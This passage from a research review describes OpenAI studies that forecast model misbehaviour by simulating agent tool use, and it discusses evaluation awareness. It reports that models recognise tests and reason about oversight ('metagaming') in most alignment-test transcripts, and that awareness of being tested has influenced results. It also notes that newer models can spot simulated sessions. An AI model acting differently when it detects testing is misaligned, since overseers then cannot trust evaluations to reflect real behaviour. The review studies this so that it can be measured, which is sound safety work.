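Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. The agent may call hundreds of tools, and the files and websites involved have usually changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to real tools could also cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses.

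They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. The model simulating the tools had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. The simulator could return the original result when the agent repeated a command from the original session, and it could often run new commands on the copy of the code.

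To test realism, another model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and judged which was real. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones, while GPT-5.5 looked worse in most categories.

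The result is promising, but the test conditions were fairly favorable. GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and tried to tell the simulations from the real thing, and the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both roles. A model that replays its own sessions will also tend to run commands whose results the simulator can copy. A new model that approaches the task differently, which is the case developers care about before release, will need more invented results. The test also used only sessions from OpenAI staff for which the full state of the code was available.

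### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Better sampling alone wouldn't prevent it, because even a representative set of requests can look artificial.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

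Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, so the researchers also looked for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. It appeared in 62% to 76% of transcripts from alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such tests.

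Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a later study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen in which all six models respected warnings less often in a test than in roughly similar situations in real Codex use. The gaps ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points. This result runs against the worry that models behave well only when they detect that they are being watched. How the models interpreted the test seems to have mattered. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified its purpose, but 22.8% of the time when they classified it as a test of resistance to prompt injection, presumably because they treated the warning as an attacker's trick. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

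It is unclear how much evaluation awareness affects attack success rates, because Williams and colleagues examined traditional tests of scheming, cheating, coding and mathematics, but no jailbreak bank. Evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain why the challenging prompts were poor predictors, since those prompts come from real conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models.

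According to the same post, a capable model in a deployment simulation may still notice that a simulated tool's responses are inconsistent and conclude that the session is artificial. The close match between simulated and real conversations was measured on GPT-5.2, and newer models are better at noticing when a session is artificial. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

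### Who has checked the forecasts

Nearly all the evidence for simulation comes from OpenAI, which chose the categories, ran the simulations and graded its own models. OpenAI published its hypotheses in advance and reported that one of them failed, which makes the work more credible than most self-assessment. The Decoder repeated the 92% and 54% figures in *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* but didn't mention that simulation had failed to beat the old rates overall.

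The check after release can also miss the grader's errors, because the same grader produced both the forecast and the "actual" rate. If it misses half of all harassment, both figures are half what they should be, and the forecast still looks accurate. The low base rate is also a problem, because one false flag per 10,000 harmless replies would add about 10 cases per 100,000, close to the measured rate for several categories in the table. The comparison therefore tests how well simulation predicts the grader's verdicts. Checking it against real failures would require people to label a sample of replies.

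Outside researchers can already repeat the WildChat experiment on any model they can query, but they need a developer's private data to check the forecasts. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements giving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire some access to its models, data and monitoring systems. The four organizations' first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so checking the forecasts for ChatGPT would need a further agreement.
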